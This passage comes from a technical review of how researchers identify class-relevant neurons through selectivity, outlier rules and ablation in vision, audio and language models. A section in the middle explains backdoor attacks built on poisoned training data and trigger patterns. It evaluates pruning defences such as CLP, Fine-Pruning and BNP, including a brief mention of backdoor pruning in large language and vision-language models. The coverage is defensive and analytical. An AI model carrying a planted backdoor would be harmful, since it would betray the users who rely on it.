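Range masking erased the target class about as well as whole-neuron masking and did less damage to the other classes, although the side effects in Llama were still severe. It also did less harm to general language ability. In the DBPedia-14 experiment, Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 12.2 with whole-neuron masking and to 7.9 with range masking. Replacing whole neurons with their averages was worse than zeroing them, raising perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8.

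Some of this advantage follows from the design. If activations are normally distributed, the range contains 98.8% of the target class's activations, so on that class the two methods do almost the same thing. On other classes, range masking zeroes fewer activations. The comparison shows that range masking is more precise but doesn't test whether the selected neurons are the right ones. In GPT-2, range masking degraded accuracy only gradually even when Haider and colleagues applied it to every neuron in the layer, which suggests that the ranges matter more than the choice of neurons.

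The results for BERT show why accuracy alone can mislead. Masking half of the neurons selected for a DBPedia-14 category lowered the model's confidence in the right answer by 79 points, but accuracy on that category fell by only 2.8 points because the right answer usually still ranked first.

The ranges are also wide. If another class has the same spread as the target but a mean one standard deviation away, 93% of its activations still fall in the target's range. At two standard deviations the share is 69%, and at three it is 31%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions overlap, and the overlap varies by model. On an emotion dataset, 42% of the comparisons between pairs of classes in Llama showed more than 75% overlap, compared with 12% in BERT.

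Their evidence that activations are normally distributed is weaker than it looks. They count a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution never differs from the normal one by more than 0.1, and more than 90% of neurons pass this test on every dataset. But a completely flat distribution would also pass, since it differs by at most 0.06. So would a distribution with two equal humps whose centres are three standard deviations apart, which a neuron might produce if it responds differently to two kinds of goldfish. The mean of such a distribution lies in the gap between the humps, and a range built around it covers many activations that the class rarely produces.

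## Backdoored networks as a test of outlier rules

Nobody knows beforehand which neurons a selection should find for an ordinary class, but this is closer to being known for a backdoored network. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone adds to a network, usually by altering its training data. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a small trigger pattern, such as a 3 × 3 pixel white square, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images as usual but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class.

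As with the mechanisms that *NeuCEPT* planted, researchers know what the network has learned. They can also measure how well the backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on images without the trigger. An outlier rule does well if removing the neurons it flags brings attack success close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Both measures are needed because a damaged network that labels every image "cat" also has an attack success rate of zero if the target class is "airplane".

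### Channel Lipschitzness pruning

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) infer that some channels must be unusually sensitive to small changes in the image, because a small trigger completely changes a backdoored network's answer. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum, it is the length of the weight vector. With weights 3 and 4, the constant is 5, so an input change of length 0.1 can change the sum by at most 0.5.

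For a channel k in layer l, an upper bound multiplies the channel's own constant by those of all earlier layers:

σ(W_k) · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here σ is the largest singular value, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds no factor. The earlier layers contribute the same product to every channel in the layer, so comparing channels within a layer requires only σ(W_k). The pruning method, known as CLP, has four steps:

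1. Merge each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it, which rescales each channel.
2. Arrange each channel's weights as a matrix with one row per input channel, and compute its largest singular value. This approximates the exact value, which is expensive to compute.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of these values in each layer.
4. Remove every channel whose value exceeds μ + u·s.

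The method uses no images and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

To check the score, Zheng and colleagues planted a backdoor in ResNet-18 and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had unusually high bounds. But the bound is only a proxy, since it depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron.

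They then tested the pruning on seven attacks per dataset. The table shows averages, in percent.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 2.8 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 97.5 | 1.9 | 63.4 | 62.4 |

The method did worst against an attack that gives each image its own trigger, but it still reduced attack success to below 10% on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed between 0.7% and 10% as the share of poisoned training images varied from 1% to 10%. The removed channels were together necessary for the backdoor and almost irrelevant to ordinary classification. Removing random channels from the same layers would have been a useful control.

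### How much depends on u

Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered u, attack success usually fell to nearly zero well before clean accuracy started to drop. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, any u between 3 and 5 worked. The range of u that worked was narrowest for an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

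The best value of u also depended on the architecture. For VGG-16 it was about 9, which didn't work on the other networks. At most one channel in 1 + u² can be u standard deviations above its layer's mean, so with u = 9 the rule can remove no more than six of 512 channels, and none from a layer of 64. Removing a few extreme channels per layer was apparently enough to disable the backdoor in VGG-16.

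Zheng and colleagues recommend setting u between 3 and 4 as a general default, but *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses u = 1 when it applies the method to models that process images and text. If the scores in a layer were normally distributed, u = 1 would remove 16% of the channels.

A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't tune u by measuring attack success. Flagged channels don't show that a network has a backdoor, because u = 3 would probably flag a few by chance even in a clean network.

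### Dormant neurons and shifted activations

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), an older method, selects neurons from the opposite end of the ranking. It builds on an earlier observation that triggers activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. It records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. It stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit, then trains the network a little more on clean data (fine-tuning).

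They tested pruning and fine-tuning separately and together. For pruning alone, they stopped once clean accuracy fell by more than 4%. The table shows attack success in percent. The traffic-sign attack has no target class, so its success rate reflects the loss of accuracy on signs with the trigger.

| Task and trigger | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
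| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but attack success fell sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, and only the next group responded to the trigger. Many of the removed neurons therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor, so Fine-Pruning can remove a backdoor without identifying the neurons responsible.

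Another kind of rule selects channels whose activations were distributed differently during training than on clean images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) describes one such method, BNP. Batch normalisation stores the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activation during training. If some training images contained a trigger, the stored values for any channel that responds to it will differ from those on clean images. For each channel, BNP computes the KL divergence between a normal distribution with the stored values and one with the values measured on clean images. It then removes channels whose divergence exceeds the layer's mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.

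For example, suppose a channel's activation has a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If 10% of the training images had the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored standard deviation is about 1.8, which gives a divergence of 0.66. A channel that doesn't respond to the trigger has a divergence close to zero. However, any other difference between the training images and the clean images would also raise the divergence.

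Experiments support the idea that triggers shift activations. *UNIT* (2024) compares ResNet-18 activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In backdoored networks, the neurons it selects have much higher activations on the triggered images, while in a clean network the activation distributions for the two sets of images are indistinguishable. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction for different images. That shift may be spread across many neurons.

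### Comparing the defences

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 defences against eight attacks, using three datasets and four architectures, in 122,236 runs. None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median performance, although CLP and BNP came close. All three had low median attack success, but the backdoor survived in many individual runs. CLP's effect on clean accuracy also varied much more than the other two methods' did, and it reduced accuracy more on EfficientNet. Because Fine-Pruning includes fine-tuning, the comparison doesn't show that its rule for choosing neurons is as good as the others.

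Dunnett and colleagues also point out that most channels in Zheng and colleagues' data respond at least slightly to the trigger, and that the channels don't form two separate clusters. Any cut-off between backdoor and clean channels is therefore partly arbitrary.

In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi (2024) found Fine-Pruning much less effective than Dunnett and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded between 25% and 76% of the time after Fine-Pruning, depending on the attack, compared with 2.7% on average after CLP. Differences in stopping rules and fine-tuning may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues also adjusted the settings of existing defences to each attack, which a real defender couldn't do.

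Their most useful experiment checked which channels each method removed. They ablated every channel on its own and measured the effect on the network's loss, separately for triggered and clean images. Some channels mattered for both. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored ResNet-18, they compared these effects with the methods' lists:

- Fine-Pruning removed 88 channels, none of which appeared to support the backdoor.
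- CLP removed 33, including likely backdoor channels but also some that mattered only for clean images.
- Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which learns a mask, also removed 33 but missed the channels with the largest effects on the backdoor.

Yet across the six attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP cut the average attack success rate to 1.5%, lower than CLP did, and reduced clean accuracy less. A method can therefore disable a backdoor without finding the neurons that matter most to it. However, the check ablated one channel at a time, so it may have missed channels that duplicate one another.

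More recently, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran over 3,000 experiments, and found that effectiveness varied substantially between setups. Over 73% of the published defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small and easy datasets. In language models, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that attacks still succeeded about 28% of the time with its best pruning method.

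Cut-offs also differ greatly between datasets. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) learns a mask based on how sensitive neurons are to small changes in their weights, then removes neurons whose mask value falls below a threshold. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) sets this threshold to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.4 for a traffic-sign dataset and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet.

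### Running the defence on a clean network

Most evaluations measure the loss of clean accuracy only in the backdoored network. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also runs the defence on a twin network as a control. The twin has the same architecture and training procedure, but its training data include at most ten poisoned images, too few for the trigger to work. If the defence also lowers the twin's clean accuracy, at least part of the loss in the backdoored network may be unrelated to removing the backdoor.

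In the main comparison, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed the network. The loss also depended on how much clean data the defender had. Fine-Pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data but by only 0.28 with all of it. A loss of clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor shared neurons with ordinary classes.

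Xu and colleagues also found that a widely used benchmark sets ANP's cut-off using attack success on the test images. When they used a rule that didn't rely on this information, the drop in the twin's accuracy after ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. CLP wasn't among the eight defences, but the same control would show how many useful channels it removes from a network with no backdoor.

### From backdoors to ordinary classes

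CLP's low attack success rates are good evidence that a few outlying channels can be necessary for a planted behaviour, but much weaker evidence that outlier selection works for ordinary classes. CLP's score doesn't use class labels, so it produces one list for the whole network and doesn't separate ski-resort neurons from hangar neurons. Finding neurons for a particular class would require a different score, which would have to be tested separately.

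Backdoor neurons are probably also easier to find than the neurons for an ordinary class. A typical trigger is a simple pattern that has to override everything else in the image, so training tends to produce a few channels that are very sensitive to it. Pictures of ski resorts vary widely and share snow, trees and houses with other scenes, so the network can recognise them by combining many moderate responses. Even for backdoors, outlier rules can fail when the planted behaviour is spread over many neurons.

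A fairer test of transfer would treat the triggered images as one more class. A researcher could apply the same contrast score and cut-off to the trigger and to each ordinary class in one network, then count how many neurons must be ablated before recognition fails. If ablating five neurons disables the backdoor but an ordinary class takes 200, finding the backdoor is little evidence of how well the rule works for that class.

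## Results in image and audio classifiers

Ordinary classes have no planted behaviour to check against, so researchers have asked whether a neuron's selectivity predicts how much damage its removal does. If it doesn't, a list of neurons chosen by selectivity can be full of ones the network hardly uses. Studies since 2018 have found conflicting results, partly because they measured damage in different ways.

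### Overall accuracy and accuracy on single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers and found that class selectivity poorly predicted a unit's importance for the task. DeepMind (2018), where they worked, made the stronger claim in a summary that highly selective neurons are no more important than non-selective ones.

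Morcos and colleagues also compared whole networks and found that those that generalised well to new images relied less on single units than those that had memorised wrongly labelled images. Batch normalisation reduced this reliance, in part by making units less selective. They suggested that networks that generalise well may keep selectivity low, but this evidence is indirect because batch normalisation also changes other aspects of training.

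The reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also found that removing any one unit hardly changes overall accuracy. However, removing a unit significantly lowered accuracy on some classes. The two results are compatible because large losses in a few classes can have little effect on an average over many.

Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out two further details of that reply. Removing a unit often improved accuracy on other classes, which offset the loss, and the class that suffered was not always the one the unit was selective for. The second is a problem for outlier selection. If a unit responds most to churches but removing it mainly harms the recognition of palaces, a selectivity score will assign it to the wrong class.

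Looking for the worst-affected class can also produce false positives. Suppose each of 1,000 classes has 50 test images, and an ablation makes a random 2% of all images newly wrong and another 2% newly right. Overall accuracy stays the same, but accuracy on the worst-affected class typically falls by five images, or ten percentage points, by chance. Testing on a second set of images would show whether accuracy on that class falls again.

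Removing units in groups can give a different result from removing them one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the weak role of selectivity for single units, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed increasing numbers of units together. Duplicate neurons could explain the difference.

### Training networks to be less selective

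Ablation tests only what happens to a network that learned with the neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective neurons at all, so they changed the training instead. Their networks minimised

classification loss − α · (mean selectivity index)

The selectivity index here compares a unit's mean activation on its preferred class with its mean activation on the other classes. Leavitt and Morcos averaged this index within each hidden layer and then across layers. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

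The table gives results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The third column converts the mean index into the ratio for a unit with that index.

| α | Mean selectivity index | Activation on the preferred class relative to the others | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | Not significantly different from ordinary training |

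Accuracy declined progressively once the index fell below 0.10. ResNet50 also improved when its units became less selective, but two networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost a little accuracy. Cutting selectivity to a tenth of its original level lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in a version of VGG16, and cutting it to a twentieth lowered accuracy by about two points in ResNet20.

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest α tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped significantly, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs. This is evidence against the explanation that accuracy fell because units raised their selectivity index by going silent on nearly all images.

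A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to directions that mix many neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations of the activation space. Penalised networks resembled ordinary ones less than they resembled each other, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, the two similarities would have been equal. They then searched for the linear combination of neurons with the highest selectivity, and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty increased. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in general.

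The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before, whatever the penalty. This makes sense, because a nearby linear readout has to separate the classes. A network penalized for having selective neurons can therefore still keep class-selective directions in the layers where researchers most often look for class neurons.

Adding a constant to all of a unit's activations also lowers its index, but the unit still separates the classes exactly as well. This can't be the full explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they penalised d′, a measure of class discrimination that doesn't change when a constant is added.

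The experiments undermine one argument for outlier selection, that a network must contain class-selective neurons because it classifies well, but they are much weaker evidence about which neurons an ordinary network uses. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that networks trained with the penalty may learn different solutions. An ordinary network could depend heavily on selective neurons even if it might have learned to classify without them.

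### Selective neurons as remnants of early training

It is puzzling that networks learn selective neurons if they don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ten copies of ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images). ResNet-50 has four successive modules, each with several layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the first three but stayed high in the last.

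Ranadive and colleagues then zeroed the channels of one module at a time, from most to least selective. As a control, they zeroed channels in random order. In the first three modules of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective channels reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones, but in the last module it reduced accuracy more. They note that Morcos and colleagues had also found selective units to be more important near the output.

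The result for the first three modules may depend on the index, which can be high for a channel that is barely active. Zeroing such a channel removes almost nothing. A randomly chosen channel is probably more active, and the random order was not matched for activation. Selective channels might therefore look unimportant partly because they have low activation.

Removing selective channels from the first and third modules did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from removing random channels stayed roughly constant. The trend was less clear in the second module. To see whether early selectivity helps a network learn, Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty against selectivity to the first three modules. Networks trained with the penalty from the start ended up significantly less accurate than ordinary ones. When the same penalty began at the end of any of the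 first five epochs, networks did almost as well as ordinary ones.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in early and middle layers are left over from a brief period in which the network needed them. They speculate that the network is nearly linear at that stage and that later layers use the selective neurons as a shortcut. Suppressing selectivity during this period doesn't seem to do permanent harm, though. When they lifted the penalty on selectivity after the first few epochs, the networks caught up, but took more than 20 further epochs to do so. Encouraging selectivity early on didn't help.

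If this account is right, a neuron in a middle layer can stand out for a class because of how training began, rather than because the finished network uses it. An outlier rule based on activations can't distinguish between these two causes.

### Activity, selectivity and damage

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared how active each neuron is, how selective it is, and how much accuracy changes without it. They used three small networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on Japanese characters and one on pictures of clothes. Each had three convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons. They ablated each neuron or filter individually by setting its incoming weights to zero.

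Meyes and colleagues then drew a map of each network, placing neurons that respond alike close together, and coloured it by each property in turn. The most active neurons for a class formed different clusters from the most selective ones. Neither set of clusters matched the neurons with the most class-specific effect on accuracy. They conclude that no single measure describes a neuron's role.

This evidence is suggestive at best. They compared the maps by eye and don't report how strongly the three properties correlate. They also measured activity on one example image per class but the other two properties on the full test set, so some mismatch was to be expected. Their measure of class-specific damage is

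(Δ_max − Δ_rest)/(Δ_max + Δ_rest)

where Δ_max is the largest change in accuracy for any class and Δ_rest is the average change for the others. If one class loses three points and the others gain two on average, the result is (−3 − 2)/(−3 + 2) = 5, whereas a unit that costs one class 30 points and leaves the others alone gets only 1. The measure therefore exaggerates the role of some units with small effects.

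Their counts of neurons per class are more useful. In the clothes network, more than twice as many neurons responded most strongly to trousers as to one of the other garments, and almost three times as many had their most class-specific effect on trousers. A rule that selects the same number of neurons for every class wouldn't fit this network. The same group's earlier paper, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

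Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and activity in combination. They used four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. For every unit, compute the difference between its mean activation on the class and on other classes (selectivity), and its average activation on all images (activity).
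2. Split the layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, and split each of these into four by activity. This gives 16 groups, each with one-sixteenth of the layer.
3. Train a linear probe to recognise the class from each group alone.
4. Zero each group and record how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all classes.

They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks. The probes did best on the most selective units, including those selective against the class (units that respond less to it than to other classes). But zeroing the units selective against the class did not affect how well the network identified it, probably because they already respond fairly weakly to pictures of the class.

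Ablating the group of neurons that was both most selective for a class and most active did by far the most damage. Ablating neighbouring groups usually did much less, especially in AlexNet and VGG16. The effect varied between classes. In AlexNet, zeroing the most selective and active group in the third convolutional layer lowered bookcases by nearly 300 places in the class ranking on average, while zeroing any group in any layer lowered juncos, a kind of bird, by no more than 60. That middle layer mattered most for bookcases, and the layer just before the output mattered most for juncos.

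Hayne and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little effect of selectivity because they sorted units by selectivity alone. Only active units matter, and this sorting mixes them with quiet ones. Selectivity would then have a weak average effect even though some selective units matter a lot.

Their design allows a partial control, since each highly active group can be compared with groups of the same size that are active but less selective. The match is inexact because they divided units by activity separately within each level of selectivity. They also report damage only for the target class, so it is unclear how much zeroing that class's most active units harms other classes. In MobileNetV2, zeroing highly active groups consistently harmed the target class, which could reflect general damage to the network.

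Counting places also gives a lot of weight to drops in rank that don't affect accuracy. If an image's correct class falls from 100th to 400th place, it adds 300 to the total even though the image was already misclassified, while a fall from first to third adds only two but creates a new error.

### An audio model, CLIP and radar images

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, examined a 36,864-neuron transformer trained on unlabelled sound recordings. They adapted LAPE, the entropy score from research on multilingual models, to find neurons for classes of sounds, languages, emotions and musical genres. The method found neurons for nearly every class. In a network with the same architecture trained on labelled sounds, it found neurons for 87% of classes on average, with about half as many neurons per class.

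The high coverage is less impressive because the method starts by keeping a fixed share of neurons. For the six languages in one speech dataset, it kept the 1% with the lowest entropy, or about 369 neurons. The six languages' lists averaged 199 neurons each, so a neuron in that pool must have appeared on more than three lists on average. Kawamura and colleagues didn't shuffle the labels to see how many neurons the rule would find for meaningless classes. The difference between the two networks is still interesting because the rule was the same for both.

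Neurons selected for female speakers in one dataset overlapped with those selected for female speakers in another, and the same was true for male speakers, although the network was trained without gender labels. Other overlaps reflected similar sound rather than shared meaning. For example, the neurons for coughing in one dataset overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in the other dataset than with its neurons for coughing.

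Kawamura and colleagues then ran two ablation tests, each with an equally large random set as a control:

- They zeroed 22 neurons that angry and happy speech had in common. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed only slightly for the others. The random set had smaller, scattered effects.
- They zeroed 26 neurons that classical music and jazz had in common. Accuracy rose for country and pop, and they report no loss for classical or jazz, which the intact system had recognised perfectly. The random set changed nothing.

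The first result fits the usual idea of class-relevant neurons. The second fits neurons that influence the prediction but aren't necessary for it. If they push the network towards "jazz", removing them could correct its mistakes on country songs it had classified as jazz, while real jazz would still have enough other evidence to be recognised. Both tests used neurons that belong to two classes, so we can't tell from either whether a list for one class is specific to that class. A single random set of neurons is also a weak control.

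In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) asks what researchers miss when they judge neurons by selectivity alone. The thesis examines ten channels in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for concepts such as fire, puppies and Arabic script. The selectivity score measures how well a channel separates pictures of the concept from other pictures, from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. All ten channels scored between 0.999 and 1.000.

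Their causal scores varied much more, from 0.08 for mushrooms to 0.31 for fashion models. Bocini computes this score by zeroing the channel, then doubling it, and measuring how far the model's final description of the image shifts. On the original scale, these scores correspond to average shifts of about 9% and 37%. One caption describes the Arabic-script neuron as having "zero causality", but its score in the table is 0.207, slightly above the average of the ten.

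Bocini picked these neurons for being highly selective, so selectivity could hardly have distinguished them. The thesis therefore can't show whether selective neurons have more causal influence than others. It also lacks a comparison with random channels, and its causal score measures how far the description shifts but not whether it moves away from the concept. The thesis does establish that neurons with the same near-perfect selectivity can differ fourfold in how much they affect the output.

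People's ability to recognise the concept varied widely too. Bocini showed volunteers pictures that strongly activated each neuron, including some generated for that purpose. They recognised fire in 87% of cases but puppies in only 20%. Bocini suggests that a combined score of selectivity, causality and robustness predicts human recognition better than selectivity alone. However, the correlation across the ten neurons was 0.33, which is not statistically significant.

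*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) most clearly separates whether a neuron responds to something from whether it is useful, although the model studied isn't a classifier. The model is a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes reconstruction worse. Singh and Krishna generated the scenes themselves, so they could run the model on the same scene with and without speckle. They copied chosen neurons' activations from the clean run into the noisy run and measured how much of the lost quality came back.

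Thirty-six neurons responded selectively to speckle, so they seemed natural candidates for repair. The alternative was to rank the neurons in the first processing block by attribution, the change in each neuron's activation times the gradient of the reconstruction score, and take the top 64.

| Neurons restored to their clean activations | Share of lost quality recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 36 speckle-selective neurons | −2.5% |
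| 64 neurons with the highest attribution | 44.7% |
| 64 neurons in the same layer that speckle changed most | 29.1% |
| 64 random neurons in the same layer (three sets) | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The first row comes from a different set of scenes than the other rows. It also compares unequal groups, because there were fewer selective neurons and only three of them were in the first block. Singh and Krishna therefore compared equal numbers of neurons in deeper layers, where those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

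Two more tests support the conclusion. Restoring the 64 neurons but holding the 36 selective ones at their noisy values preserved 96.5% of the improvement. Copying in clean activations from a different scene, adjusted to make an equally large change, worsened reconstruction by 20.2% of the original loss. The 64 neurons evidently carry information about the scene, so correcting them helps only if the correction comes from the right scene.

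Attribution had an advantage because it ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the same score used to judge them, but the ranking also worked on new scenes. The ranking didn't carry over to another task. When Singh and Krishna trained a land cover classifier from the same model, restoring the 64 neurons made no clear difference, while restoring the entire first block helped. A neuron's relevance can therefore depend on what the model is used for, even when the input and the noise are the same.

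### Removing a class from a network

One way to test a list of neurons for a class is to delete the class by disabling those neurons, then measure the network's accuracy on that class and on the others. If the neurons listed for goldfish are the ones required to recognise goldfish, disabling them should make the network unable to recognise that class without affecting its accuracy on other classes.

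A network can do well on both measures without losing anything from its hidden layers. Subtracting 1,000 from the goldfish score in the last layer brings accuracy on goldfish to zero. It changes the predictions for other pictures only where the network had mistaken them for goldfish, and it leaves every hidden activation unchanged. A new readout trained on the hidden layers can therefore recover the class.

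Ablating neurons can have a similar result by accident. Meyes and colleagues disabled filters in the first layer of their network for Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one character and by 0.4 on another. In the later hidden layers, pictures of the same class stayed about as close together as before, and clear deterioration appeared only in the output layer. Their measure combines all ten classes on a two-dimensional map, so it could miss part of the damage to one character. Still, the result suggests that poor accuracy on a class is weak evidence that the network has lost the information about it.

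A probe trained on the hidden layers after the deletion would be a better test, but its result also needs a baseline. The audio model was trained without genre labels, yet a linear readout trained on its output recognised classical music and jazz perfectly. A network may therefore separate goldfish from other animals even if it never learned the class, because it has learned useful features of animals. The fairest comparison is with a network trained from scratch without goldfish images. If the probe does no better on the edited network than on that one, little class-specific information remains.

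A class is harder to delete when it shares neurons with another. The 22 neurons common to anger and happiness affected recognition of both emotions, so using them to delete anger would also damage recognition of happiness.

### Which disagreements are real

Much of the apparent conflict follows from the choice of damage measure and the way each study grouped the neurons.

| Study | How the neurons were chosen | Where damage was measured | Result |
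| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morcos and colleagues | Single units, compared by selectivity | All classes together | Selectivity predicts damage poorly |
| *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* | Single units | Each class | Large losses for some classes |
| Ranadive and colleagues, first three modules | Growing groups, most selective first | All classes together | Less damage than random groups |
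| Ranadive and colleagues, last module | Growing groups, most selective first | All classes together | More damage than random groups |
| Hayne and colleagues | One-sixteenth of a layer, by selectivity and activity | Target class | Most damage from units high in both |
| Kawamura and colleagues, emotions | 22 neurons common to two classes | Each class | Losses mainly for the two classes |
| Kawamura and colleagues, genres | 26 neurons common to two classes | Each class | Gains for two other classes |

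The first dispute, between Morcos and colleagues and the reply to them, is mostly about measurement, since a neuron can be unimportant for overall accuracy but important for one class. Leavitt and Morcos don't contradict either side, because they asked whether a network has to learn selective neurons, not whether an existing network uses them.

Bau and colleagues picked the neurons in their ski-resort experiment by importance, so the result is also compatible with a weak role for selectivity. Small sets of necessary neurons can exist even if selectivity is a poor way to find them.

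One of the two disagreements that seem real concerns middle layers. Ranadive and colleagues found that selective channels there matter less than random ones, whereas Hayne and colleagues found that selective and active units in a middle layer of AlexNet were crucial for classifying bookcases. The studies used different networks, selectivity scores and measures of damage, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Settling it would require removing groups of equal size and activity from one network and reporting the damage both to the target class and overall.

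The other question is whether the class a neuron prefers is the one that loses accuracy when that neuron is removed. This was true of the emotion neurons and of the most selective and active units that Hayne and colleagues removed, though they didn't report the effect on other classes. It wasn't true of the music neurons or of some units in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. That paper also calculated the correlation between selectivity and loss of accuracy, which Hayne and colleagues describe as weak. A better accuracy measure can't resolve the mismatch, because it appears when researchers look at each class separately. Anyone who selects neurons for a class by their activations therefore has to check which classes those neurons affect.

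## Results in language and vision-language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It has no fixed list of classes, so researchers looking for class-relevant neurons define the classes themselves by sorting the inputs. A class can be a language, the culture shown in a picture, a task such as answering science questions, or a kind of request that the model should refuse. The model's output rarely includes the class, so there may be no class accuracy to measure. Instead, researchers usually measure how much worse the model predicts text of that class after an ablation, using the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) or the perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

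### Neurons for a language

Later work followed the approach of LAPE, an entropy score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to pick neurons that fire mainly for one or a few languages. The main causal result, as summarised in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), is that a small set of neurons, mostly in early and late layers, strongly influences which language the model writes in, and manipulating them can change it. This left open whether strengthening these neurons makes a model better at a language, and which properties of the language they respond to.

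In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-specific neurons could help a model transfer a task from one language to another. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English and tested them on it in other languages. During the test, they fixed the activation of each of the target language's neurons at zero or at its mean, 10th percentile or 90th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language. If these neurons are responsible for the model's ability in Hindi, for example, holding them at values typical of Hindi might help it answer Hindi questions.

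Changing the activations of language-specific neurons rarely improved task performance. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, no setting raised accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points, and most lowered it. Results varied far more on XQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. Holding LAPE's Chinese neurons at their mean cut Llama's exact matches from 56% to 10%. The F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many of the new answers were probably close to the right ones.

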